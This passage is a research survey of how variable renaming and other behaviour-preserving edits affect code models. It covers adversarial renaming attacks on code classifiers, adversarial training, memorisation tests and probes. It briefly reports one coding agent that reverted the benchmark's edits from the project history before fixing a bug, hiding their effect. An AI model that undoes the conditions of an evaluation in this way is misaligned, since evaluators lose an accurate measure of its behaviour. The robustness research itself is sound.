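Models trained on the same data could all learn an association that holds in code generally, such as the one between "filename" and files. They could also all learn an accidental one, for instance if one project in the data used an odd name hundreds of times. Failures based on either kind would transfer between the models, but only the first kind would reveal something that the models use on most ordinary programs. Networks trained on similar data may also share the same interference between features, as in the experiments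 on superposition.

A shared tokeniser, which splits names into fragments, may also help explain why edits transfer between models. OASIS and Voyage-code-3 use the same one, and Nomic's is almost identical. When Wang and colleagues made Python edits on OASIS, the gains there had rank correlations of 0.84 with those on Nomic and 0.88 with those on Voyage-code-3, compared with 0.75 for CodeT5+. The three models may also be similar in other ways. A shared tokeniser wasn't necessary for transfer, because edits made on CodeT5+, which has a much smaller vocabulary, transferred to all three.

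Researchers could separate these explanations by training two networks on code from different projects, with different tokenisers and no shared pre-trained model. If edits found on one network fooled the other much more often than random names did, the cause could not be a shared tokeniser or a quirk of a shared project.

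## Failures on tasks whose answer does not depend on names

Unlike a good summary, a program's output doesn't depend on variable names. If renaming variables changes a model's prediction of the output, the failure can't be due to the loss of information the model needed. Output prediction extends the type-prediction test by Shen and colleagues, in which the code alone also determined the answer, to a task that takes many more steps.

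Bug repair depends less clearly on reasoning alone. Renaming local variables does not change whether a patch passes its tests, but a bug is a gap between what code does and what its author intended, and names may be the best clue to that intention. Failure to repair renamed code is therefore weaker evidence of a reasoning mistake than failure to predict its output.

### Predicting what a program returns

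In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions. The model reads a function and a call such as f(17) and must give the exact return value. For the renaming test, the researchers drew new names from 50 popular Python projects, choosing common names most often, so the names were familiar but unlikely to fit. In a separate test, they changed the structure by swapping operands or blocks of code, exchanging for and while loops, and inserting dead code. They ran the edited programs to check that the outputs stayed the same.

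| Model | Original | Variables renamed | Structure changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 open-weight models (2024–2025) | 44.1% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |

Renaming lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, or by 2.8 points with GPT-5.2 excluded. The structural edits lowered accuracy slightly more, by an average of 4.9 points across all 14 models, and were clearly more harmful than renaming for GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro. These results do not suggest that the models depend especially on names.

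To check whether a fall could be due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at the answers that changed. If L right answers became wrong and G wrong answers became right, the test asks whether

(L − G)² / (L + G)

is larger than chance would produce. As with invariance failure, it matters how many answers changed in each direction. Renaming had a significant effect on 6 of the 14 models at the 5% level, and so did the structural edits.

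The length of the computation mattered more than either edit. The models were right 59% of the time when a run of the program involved at most one decision, such as a loop check or an if condition, and 34% of the time when it involved more than 27. The longer runs come from different programs, which may also be harder in other ways.

CRUXEval can't show much about informative names, because every function in it is called f. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced names with placeholders in both CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench programs are people's solutions to problems from the website LeetCode and have descriptive function names. Across 17 models, mostly from 2024, accuracy fell by 2.4 points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench. We would expect this difference if models use descriptive names even when they don't need to, but a descriptive function name may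 also help a model recall a well-known problem and its solution.

Le and colleagues compared several kinds of new names on more complicated programs. The table averages their results for GPT-4o (2024), DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder 480B (all 2025).

| Names | ClassEval (37 programs) | LiveCodeBench (96 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders | 81.4% | 83.5% |
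| Strings that look alike | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from an unrelated field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading names | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Misleading names, such as compute_max for a function that adds numbers, did the least harm on LiveCodeBench. They should have done the most if the models' errors came mainly from relying on the meaning of names. The look-alike strings did the most harm on both sets although they suggest nothing about the code, probably because the models had trouble telling the variables apart. The sample is small, and on ClassEval a difference of three points amounts to about one program.

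Recognising which algorithm a program implements is another task whose answer lies in the code. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), language models still recognised most implementations after the researchers gave the identifiers random names. The researchers suggest that renaming may even have prevented some false matches, for example on a method called "sort" that doesn't implement bubble sort.

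### Step-by-step reasoning

A model that works through a program line by line can record each variable's value as it goes, which a model that has to answer at once can't do. A name is then useful mainly for finding that value again, so step-by-step reasoning should make renaming less harmful.

Lam and colleagues tested this by combining structural edits, including replacing names with placeholders, rewriting conditions and adding code that never affects the result. They also added three kinds of misleading text: comments that contradict the code, print statements with similar messages, and a plausible but false hint about the program's result. The table gives the average relative loss, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% loss.

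| Edit | Immediate answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| All structural edits together | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Misleading comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Misleading print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| False hint | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Reasoning also raised accuracy on the unedited programs. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.8%, and its relative loss from the structural edits fell from 19.7% to 4.9%. The model could evidently follow most of these programs, but often didn't when it answered immediately. So a wrong immediate answer doesn't show that a model can't use a program's structure.

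Telling DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) to ignore comments helped much more when it reasoned step by step. On LiveCodeBench programs with misleading comments, the instruction raised its score only from 39.7% to 41.8% without such reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, the score rose from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below its 92.1% on the unedited programs.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did better still. o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, all from early 2025, lost at most 1.75 points when all the structural edits were applied together, so renaming can't have lowered their accuracy much. But false hints lowered o3-mini's accuracy on LiveCodeBench by 20 points at the low reasoning setting and by 28 at the high one, so more reasoning made the loss larger. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost no more than 2.3 points with false hints.

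The hints also made the models' reasoning much longer. On 4 of 479 questions, QwQ-32B produced more than 32,000 tokens. In a case that Lam and colleagues examined, it first worked out the correct output, then produced text that mentioned the hint and expressed doubt about the calculation. It repeated the calculation many times and finally wrote "Hmm" over and over. Lam and colleagues sampled three immediate answers per question but only one step-by-step answer, so small differences in the step-by-step results may be due to chance.

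### Repairing bugs in small programs

In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) applied eight behaviour-preserving edits to 164 short Java programs with known bugs, producing 1,450 edited programs. They tested five repair models that other researchers had fine-tuned from PLBART and CodeT5, two small models from 2021. A model had ten attempts at each bug and succeeded if any patch passed all the tests. The renaming edits replaced one name per program with a natural alternative, chosen by the same method as in ALERT.

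| Edit | Change in the reported share of bugs fixed, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | −50.5% to −57.3% |
| Rename the method | −3.1% to −8.0% |
| Rename a parameter | −5.9% to +4.7% |
| Exchange for and while loops | −4.8% to −16.8% |
| Add error handling | −10.4% to −42.9% |

These are relative changes. For the base version of CodeT5, renaming a local variable lowered the reported share of bugs fixed from 24.8% to 12.3%. Rabbi and Yang seem to have divided the number of fixed bugs by the total number of bugs plus the number fixed. If so, the model fixed 33 of every 100 bugs before the edit and 14 after it. They give no confidence intervals, but a fall of that size in all five models is unlikely to be due to chance.

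They suggest that the models rely on patterns of names learned in training. This doesn't explain why renaming a parameter in the same way made so little difference. Changing a method's name also did little harm, though that name is usually the best clue to what the code is for. Memory of the original solutions wouldn't explain the pattern either, since a remembered patch could contain an old parameter name as easily as an old local one. It is hard to treat the large drop as evidence of how these models use names without knowing how the failed patches went wrong.

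### Coding agents on equivalent codebases

A coding agent is a language model that can search a codebase, edit files and run commands. Its task usually comes with a description of the problem, so it doesn't have to infer the programmer's intention from names. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 54 real software problems from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They used Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and three models from 2026, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B. They ran each model with two scaffolds (the software through which a model acts), for a total of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

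For each problem, an agent made 20 attempts on the original codebase and one attempt on each of 20 edited versions. A program generated each version by choosing 3 of 14 kinds of edit and applying them at random places, without using the agent's results to find harmful ones. The researchers made only one attempt per version because this gives the most precise average for a fixed budget. With R attempts in total and K attempts per version, the variance of the estimated success rate is

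(Kσ² + ν) / R,

where σ² is how much the success rate varies between versions and ν is the average randomness of the agent on one version. Repeating attempts on the same version reduces only the agent's randomness, so K = 1 is best.

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 6. The largest fall was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro with the simpler scaffold, mini-SWE agent. Three problems accounted for about two-thirds of that fall. The intervals cover only variation between attempts on these particular problems, so they don't show how large the effect would be on others. Effects on single problems are even less certain, since only 14 of their 432 intervals excluded zero, which is no more than we might expect by chance.

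These drops are small compared with most of the earlier ones, but on SWE-bench Verified, agents' successful attempts cost between 4% and 23% more on the edited codebases.

Renaming was only one of the 14 kinds of edit, and it replaced the names of some local variables with synonyms where possible. About a fifth of the versions would have included it, so the averages mostly reflect other edits. Two of the other kinds put words from the problem description in code that does nothing. In one attempt, Opus 4.5 searched the codebase for a keyword and was misled by these words. A programmer using the same search could make the same mistake. MiniMax M2.5 once noticed the edits in the project's history and undid them all before fixing the bug, which would hide any effect they had.

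### Memorisation as a rival explanation

Benchmarks are public, so a model may have been trained on their programs and answers. It might then do worse on any altered copy, whether or not it relies on names in new code. One way to test for this is to keep the same program and change the question.

Spiess and colleagues generated ten new inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval programs. They also reworded the prompt to tell the model to consider data types and possible errors.

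| Question | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, original prompt | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| New inputs, original prompt | 96.6% | 99.4% | 79.6% |
| Original inputs, reworded prompt | 97.1% | 99.4% | 76.2% |
| New inputs, reworded prompt | 96.9% | 99.3% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points when only the input changed and 23 when only the prompt changed, close to its losses after renaming and restructuring. The model may have memorised many of the benchmark's answers in their usual wording, and 76% to 80% may be its accuracy when it has to work them out. If so, its 23-point fall after renaming is almost no evidence that it relies on names.

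Spiess and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They suggested that GPT-5 Nano was more robust than GPT-5.2 because OpenAI may have stored Nano's weights at lower precision, which can make a network less prone to overfitting. They also found that GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an error under the reworded prompt in about 4% of the cases it had originally got right, but they couldn't explain the rest of that fall.

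The scores may also have been affected by the companies' default settings, which the researchers used and which could have let some models reason for longer than others. If GPT-5.2 reasoned little, its 76% would be unsurprising, since GPT-4o scored 71% on CRUXEval when it answered immediately. But GPT-5.2's 99% on the original questions would then be even harder to explain without it having memorized them, unless the settings differed between the first run and the later ones.

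Memorised answers explain much less of the other models' losses. The 11 open-weight models lost 1.1 points on average with new inputs, compared with 3.0 after renaming. GPT-5 Nano lost 0.2 points with new inputs but 9.3 after structural edits. A model could still remember a program and what it does, which would help with new inputs but not after the program's text had changed.

Names can also prompt a model to recall a program it has seen. Le and colleagues gave models new inputs and counted how often they answered with the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick's counts were 9, 5 and 3, while DeepSeek V3 never did it. The counts are small, and a model might naturally give the old output by mistake if the new input is similar. But the fall after renaming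 suggests that the names helped GPT-4o recognise programs it had seen. In such cases the model relies on names to identify a particular program, not to judge what the code does.

### Training models on known tasks

To measure memory directly, researchers need to know what a model has seen. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) meets this requirement for tasks in TLA+, a language for specifying how a computer system may behave. The model reads an English description and writes a specification, which a program checks. As in output prediction, the correct behaviour doesn't depend on the names.

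The researchers first renamed everything in 111 tasks. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) fell from 28.3% to 18.2%, a loss of 10.1 points (95% interval 5.0 to 15.7). Most of this loss came from the grading, because the checker looked for properties by name and in 78 tasks the description left out at least one required name. A model might guess a conventional name like TypeOK, but not its replacement, Octvcq. When the researchers compared behaviour instead, on the 90 tasks where they could, Opus 4.8 lost only 3.1 points (−0.9 to 7.3) and GPT-5 (August 2025) lost none (−3.6 to 3.3).

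They then split the tasks into two halves and fine-tuned one copy of a model on each half, so that one copy had seen each task and the other hadn't. If c is a model's success rate on a task with the original names and r its rate after renaming, the part of the loss due to memory is the average over tasks of

(c − r) for the copy that saw the task − (c − r) for the copy that did not.

The table gives the results in percentage points, graded by behaviour, with 95% intervals.

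| | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (2024) | Gemma 4 31B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from training on a task | 7.6 (3.8 to 12.0) | 8.0 (3.6 to 12.9) |
| Loss after renaming, unseen tasks | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) |
| Additional loss on seen tasks | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

Qwen lost accuracy even on tasks it hadn't trained on, so unfamiliar names alone can reduce accuracy. The additional loss on tasks it had trained on is about as large, but both intervals include zero.

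The probabilities that the models gave to the correct specification show the effect of memory more clearly. Training on a task raised Qwen's average log-probability per token by 0.34 with the original names but only 0.18 after renaming. Part of this difference came from words and symbols that the researchers hadn't changed, which supports the idea that names help a model recall the text around them.

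"Unseen" means only that a task was missing from the fine-tuning data. The specifications are public, so both copies may have been trained on them before fine-tuning, and some of the loss on unseen tasks could come from memorization. Comparing original and renamed versions of problems written after a model's training ended would show how much harm the new names do when the model could not have memorized the answers. The researchers also trained each copy only once, so the intervals do not include variation between training runs.

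## What retraining and internal measurements show

Retraining is one way to test whether a failure came from something the model had learned. If code2vec fails on renamed programs because it learned to associate certain names with certain labels, then training it on programs where that association doesn't hold should remove the failures, and the improvement should carry over to other edits that change names. If the model becomes robust only to the exact edits in its training data, it has probably learned little beyond how to handle those edits.

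This test has a weakness because retraining produces a new network, which may work differently from the old one. Measurements inside a network don't change its weights, but they have other problems.

### Training on attacked programs

Adversarial training attacks a network while it is still learning. For each training program x with label y, Yefet and colleagues used one step of DAMP's untargeted search to produce an altered program x′. They then adjusted code2vec's weights θ to minimise

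J(θ, x, y) + J(θ, x′, y).

The first term is low when the network labels the original program correctly, and the second is low when it gives the altered program the same label. A sorting method keeps the label "sort" even when its array has a misleading name, so that name becomes less useful for predicting any other label. Training took about three times as long as usual.

The share of correct answers that survived untargeted renaming rose from 6.0% to 68.80%. F1 on the methods that the original network had named correctly fell from 100 to 94.98. The new network probably still used variable names, since a network trained without them scored only 90.40.

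The targeted attack results are what we would expect if adversarial training had mainly broken learned associations, but ten labels are too few to be sure. For four of the ten labels (mergeFrom, size, value and run), names picked by counting had worked better than DAMP's, which pointed to learned associations. Before adversarial training, DAMP produced these four labels for an average of 45.8% of methods, compared with 33.7% for the other six. After training, the averages were 1.9% for the four and 10.7% for the other six.

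Robustness to an added unused variable rose even more, from about 22% to 99.33%. Yefet and colleagues don't say whether the altered training programs contained only renamed variables or also added ones. If they contained only renamed variables, the improvement carried over to a different edit of the same feature, which supports the view that the failures came from learned names. If they also contained added variables, the network may have learned to ignore variables that the program never uses.

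Training on attacked programs doesn't always help this much. Yefet and colleagues also trained a network normally, then trained it for a single pass on altered programs only. After renaming, 13.59% of its answers stayed the same, and its F1 fell to 85.12.

*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* tested adversarial training with eight kinds of edit. The table gives F1 for predicted method names in one Java dataset, before and after a gradient-based attack that makes one edit.

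| Training | seq2seq, unedited | seq2seq, attacked | code2seq, unedited | code2seq, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 | 17.2 | 39.2 | 19.6 |
| One random edit added per program | 32.6 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 19.7 |
| Most harmful edit, with random wording | 38.1 | 30.1 | 40.0 | 23.5 |
| Most harmful edit, with wording chosen by gradient | 37.8 | 32.8 | 40.6 | 27.5 |

Adversarial training raised seq2seq's score on unedited code by 5.5 points. Yefet and colleagues found a loss of accuracy, but partly because they tested only methods that the original network had named correctly.

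Code2seq gained less robustness. The researchers suggest that one edit can affect several of the syntax-tree paths that code2seq samples, which would make the model harder to protect.

Training on single edits also helped against sequences of five edits, where the ordinary seq2seq network scored 9.8 and the adversarially trained one scored 29.7. However, the sequences combined the same eight kinds of edit used in training, so this result doesn't show whether the robustness carries over to other kinds of edit.

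### Training on one edit and testing on another

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme used edited programs to test six pre-trained models that detect security flaws. The edits included renaming parameters or the function, reordering parameters, inserting comments or code that never runs, moving the code into a separate function, and adding white space. They applied each edit to every training program, trained a model on the result, and tested that model on programs altered by the same edit and, separately, by each of the others.

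The table gives the accuracy on unedited C functions from the Devign dataset, followed by the average change in percentage points under each arrangement.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Edit in testing only | Same edit in training and testing | Different edits in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
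| CodeBERT | 65.1% | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| PLBart | 63.3% | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 |

Training on the same edit used in the test restored most of the lost accuracy, but training on a different edit made every model slightly worse than no special training. On a second dataset, VulDeePecker, F1 fell by an average of 4.3 points without special training, 0.8 points after training on the same edit and 5.9 points after training on a different one. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to the edits in their training data.

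Most of these pairs of edits change different features, so a model that is retrained on one edit and still fails on the other isn't necessarily brittle. Training on random parameter names can teach a model not to rely on parameter names, but it doesn't teach the model to ignore comments. A later failure on inserted comments therefore doesn't show that the model learned nothing general about names. Testing that would require two different edits of the same feature.

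According to Risse and Böhme, earlier studies found that robustness gained by training on one attack carried over to others to some extent. For example, training on ALERT's renamings made models more robust to MHM's. Shen and colleagues found a similar effect in summarisation, where fine-tuning CodeT5 on programs with placeholder names improved its scores on programs with borrowed names.

The further loss of accuracy may also have occurred because Risse and Böhme applied the edit to all the training programs, so the models saw no unedited code during fine-tuning. Adversarial training, by contrast, keeps the ordinary programs. When they instead trained each model on a random mixture of edits, leaving out only the one used for testing, the model recovered some, but not all, of the lost accuracy. Some edits in the mixture resembled the one left out, since several of them add comments.

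Names played only a small part in these failures. Renaming the parameters or the function changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model, and adding a call to a new function that returns nothing lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points.

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A detector that ignores names might still not base its predictions on the flaw itself. To test for this, Risse and Böhme paired about 13,100 vulnerable functions with the versions programmers wrote to fix them. A fix often changes only a few lines, so both versions usually share most of their names and much of their structure. Unlike the usual attack, which preserves the correct answer, this test changes it while leaving most of the program the same.

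The table shows the average accuracy of the six models.

| Training data | Ordinary test functions | Vulnerable and patched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary functions | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Vulnerable and patched pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

A model that classified both versions of every function the same way would score 50% on the pairs. The models trained on ordinary functions scored between 29.4% and 52.7%, so none of them could reliably distinguish a flaw from its fix. CodeBERT, which scored 29.4%, flagged patched functions far more often than vulnerable ones. Ignoring the fixes can't explain this, because that would produce a score of 50%. The patched functions may resemble vulnerable functions in the training data.

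Some of the labels are wrong. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and found that 68 contained a flaw and 23 did not; they couldn't decide about the other nine. If a quarter of the pairs contain no real flaw, a perfect detector would match the labels on only half the functions in those pairs and score about 87% overall. Bad labels therefore can't explain scores near or below 50%.

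Renaming barely affects these models, but they don't seem to base their verdicts on the flaw either. Similarly, the detectors that Suneja and colleagues tested often reported a flaw that was no longer there. A detector could pass a renaming test and still be useless for checking whether a patch works.

### Removing a suspected feature

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, also found that random new names had little effect on such detectors. They then tried names associated with the wrong answer, giving safe test functions the names that occurred most often in vulnerable training functions and never in safe ones, and doing the reverse for vulnerable functions.

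In one example, a function in the FFmpeg video software fails to release memory properly. CodeBERT gave it a 95% probability of being vulnerable. After the researchers renamed `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, the probability fell to 23%, although the function still leaked memory.

On the Devign test set, CodeBERT's F1 stayed at 61 with random names but fell to 52 with names drawn from the five most frequent on the opposite list. On Big-Vul, a larger dataset in which fewer than 6% of functions are vulnerable, random names lowered F1 from 36 to 32 and opposite names lowered it to 21. F1 fell further when the inserted text was dead code, which never runs, containing calls to library functions typical of the wrong class. This code lowered UniXcoder's F1 on Devign from 63 to 34, while other dead code lowered it only to 62.

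Rahman and colleagues chose these names by counting, without using the model, and applied them to both vulnerable and safe functions. This makes a learned association the most likely cause. But the names were also very common in the training data, and the random names probably weren't. In *STRATA*, fairly common words had the longest vectors and did the most damage, whatever they meant. Giving functions equally common names from their own class would help show whether the association or the frequency is responsible, because such names should do little harm if the association is the cause.

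Next, the researchers tried to remove the influence of these features without retraining the underlying model. Their argument is that junior developers, for example, might like the name `myvar` and also write more vulnerable code. The name would then help to predict flaws without causing any. If m stands for the suspicious names and library calls, they want the prediction

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | x, m) P(m), with the sum over all values of m.

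The left side is the probability of label Y if someone had set the code to x, regardless of who usually writes such code. The right side averages the prediction over the names found in many functions, so the result doesn't depend on any particular set of names. Suppose a function's predicted probability of being vulnerable is 0.9 with names typical of vulnerable code and 0.3 with names typical of safe code. If both sets are equally common, the result is 0.6.

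The researchers trained a small classifier on the detector's final internal representation of a function and an early-layer representation of a partner function. They chose a partner that had the same label and shared suspicious names with the first function, so the classifier could learn about names from the partner. At test time, they combined each function with 40 randomly chosen partners and averaged the predictions. However, the function's own representation still contains information about its names, and nothing forces the classifier to ignore that information.

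The table compares the original detectors with this method on Devign, using F1 multiplied by 100.

| Model and edit | Original, unedited | Original, edited | New method, unedited | New method, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, variables renamed | 61 | 52 | 65 | 58 |
| GraphCodeBERT, variables renamed | 63 | 58 | 63 | 61 |
| UniXcoder, variables renamed | 64 | 52 | 66 | 54 |
| CodeBERT, calls inserted | 61 | 52 | 66 | 62 |
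| GraphCodeBERT, calls inserted | 63 | 47 | 65 | 52 |
| UniXcoder, calls inserted | 64 | 35 | 68 | 57 |

The new method's scores under renaming attacks are higher, but so are most of its scores on unedited code. Renaming now lowers CodeBERT's score by 7 points instead of 9 and GraphCodeBERT's by 2 instead of 5, but it still lowers UniXcoder's by 12. The partners in this version were real functions with their own names, so the modest gains carried over to an edit that the training hadn't included.

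For inserted calls, the loss shrank much more in UniXcoder, from 29 points to 11. But in this version the researchers had inserted suspicious calls into the partner functions as dead code, as the attack does. When they instead picked real functions that already shared such calls, the loss grew in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT and shrank to 19 points in UniXcoder. Much of the protection on Devign therefore seems to have come from training on the same kind of edit. On Big-Vul, no version raised F1 above 14 when the attack inserted calls.

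The best evidence that the method removed something misleading comes from tests on other projects. With training on Big-Vul and testing on Devign, the method raised F1 by 7 to 10 points for CodeBERT, by 6 to 14 for UniXcoder and by at most 4 for GraphCodeBERT. With training on Devign and testing on Big-Vul, the gains were only one or two points for CodeBERT and UniXcoder. The test programs were unedited. If the original detectors had learned names peculiar to their training projects, reducing the influence of those names should raise F1 on other projects. But averaging 40 predictions can also make a classifier more accurate for unrelated reasons, so the gains don't prove that names were responsible.

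Risse and Böhme point out that Rahman and colleagues didn't test their method on kinds of edit it wasn't designed for. A method that targets names and library calls could leave a detector just as sensitive to comments or parameter order as it was before.

### Learning to write equivalent programs

More recent work trains language models to produce behaviour-preserving edits themselves. In *SEMREP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model first learns to rewrite a program without changing what it does. It receives a reward

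α · [the new program compiles] + β · [it gives the same outputs on the tests],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The model then learns to carry out instructions such as fixing a bug or making a program faster. When it receives a task, it writes equivalent versions of the program before attempting the requested change.

The researchers report that this model was 6.7% more robust to behaviour-preserving edits than one trained on instructions alone with the same training budget. On a benchmark of real editing tasks, the version based on QwQ-32B solved 57.41% of problems in one run, compared with 53.70% for the instruction-only model. These percentages fit a set of 108 problems, which would make the difference four problems.

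Learning many ways to write the same program could make a model rely less on any one of them, which would be the kind of carry-over that Risse and Böhme failed to find. But the model also rewrites its input before answering, so it may replace a confusing version with a more familiar one and then handle that as before, much as Mu and colleagues restored correct answers by replacing unnatural names. Experimenters could separate these effects by attacking the trained model with the rewriting step switched off. The overall figure also doesn't show whether the gain came from names, structure or both.

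### What probes and interventions measure

Measurements inside a network start from its hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer passes to the next one. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from this state. If h is the hidden state, a common kind of probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are learned and σ turns the result into a probability. If a probe can tell from h whether a variable was called `array` or `ttypes`, the state contains information about the name.

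A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's internal state, but the network may not use that information to answer. A model that writes code, for example, has to keep track of names so that it can repeat them later, even if they don't affect its judgement of what the code does. Researchers need to change the state to find out whether the information affects the answer.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) compare one such method, the interchange intervention, to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs, copies a variable's value from the first run into the second, and lets the second continue. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, that variable controls the output.

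A network has no labelled variables to copy, so the experimenter has to find the directions in the hidden state that carry the information. If the columns of R are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the intervention replaces the base input's state h(b) with

h(b) + R Rᵀ (h(s) − h(b)),

where h(s) is the state for the source input. Suppose the states have only two numbers, with h(b) = (2, 5) and h(s) = (−1, 3), and R picks out the first. The new state is (−1, 5), which takes the first number from the source and keeps the second from the base. The network then finishes its calculation from this state.

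Even this doesn't prove that the network normally uses those directions. Campos and colleagues note that a copied state can act through pathways the model doesn't ordinarily use, and that more than one set of directions may work. Adversarial programs pose a similar problem, since the mixed state may be as unusual for the later layers as a strange name is for the whole network. The researchers repeated their measurements with random directions as a control.

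### Which signals survive a change of language or benchmark

Campos and colleagues wanted to predict when a language model's judgement of code is right. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote solutions to programming problems and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each one was correct. The researchers used tests to establish which solutions worked. The models' judgements were mediocre, with balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracy on working and on failing programs) between 57% and 74%.

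The researchers compared several signals of whether the model's verdict was right. One was confidence, the probability the model gives to its own answer. Another was an ordinary probe, which reads the whole hidden state. For the two causal methods, they first learned six directions that switched the base program's verdict to the source program's when copied from the source to the base. One method trained a probe on those directions alone. The other copied the directions into 16 other examples and checked how consistently the verdict followed.

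The table gives the probability that a signal ranks a right verdict above a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers trained the signals on solutions in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on the same language or a different one, always with new problems.

| Signal | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
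| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Probe on causal directions | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Copying causal directions | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

Within one language, the ordinary probe did as well on Qwen3-Coder as either causal method, but its score fell three times as much when the language changed, probably because it had learned patterns specific to one language. Random sets of six directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61 in a new language, so using fewer directions doesn't explain why the causal probe was more robust. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the other signals.

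Changing the benchmark lowered scores more. LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that require calling libraries. Signals trained on LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.453 and 0.485 on BigCodeBench, below both chance and the model's plain confidence (0.552).

Directions that control a model's answer can also carry little information about whether that answer is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the learned directions produced the intended verdict 91–95% of the time, but a probe on those directions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language.

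When Campos and colleagues used the signals to predict whether a program was correct, the causal methods lost their advantage in new languages. The scores for this task, between 0.67 and 0.81, overstate how well the signals detect correct programs, because much of their success came from recognising problems that the model tends to get wrong. Among solutions to the same problem, the signals ranked a working program above a failing one only 58–64% of the time. A probe, like a code model, can thus take a shortcut by predicting correctness from the difficulty of the problem instead of from the program.

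### An intervention on names

The directions in this study encode a verdict that may depend on both names and structure. To measure how much a model uses names, researchers would need directions that encode only information about names.

Researchers could look for these directions with the crossed programs that Shen and colleagues used. One set would contain a sorting routine and a search routine, each with its own names, and a crossed version of the sorting routine that uses the search routine's names. They would learn directions in the model's activations such that copying the values along them from the search routine into the original sorting routine makes the model answer as it does for the crossed version. Copying the values along the same directions between two programs with different structures but the same names should not change the model's answer.

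If the directions passed both checks on new programs, the experimenter could use them on ordinary code. Replacing the name information in the model's internal state with that from a program full of placeholder names would show how often the model depends on informative names, without giving it an unusual program as input. However, the later layers would still receive an artificial state, and if names and structure share directions through superposition, replacing the name information would also disturb the structural information.
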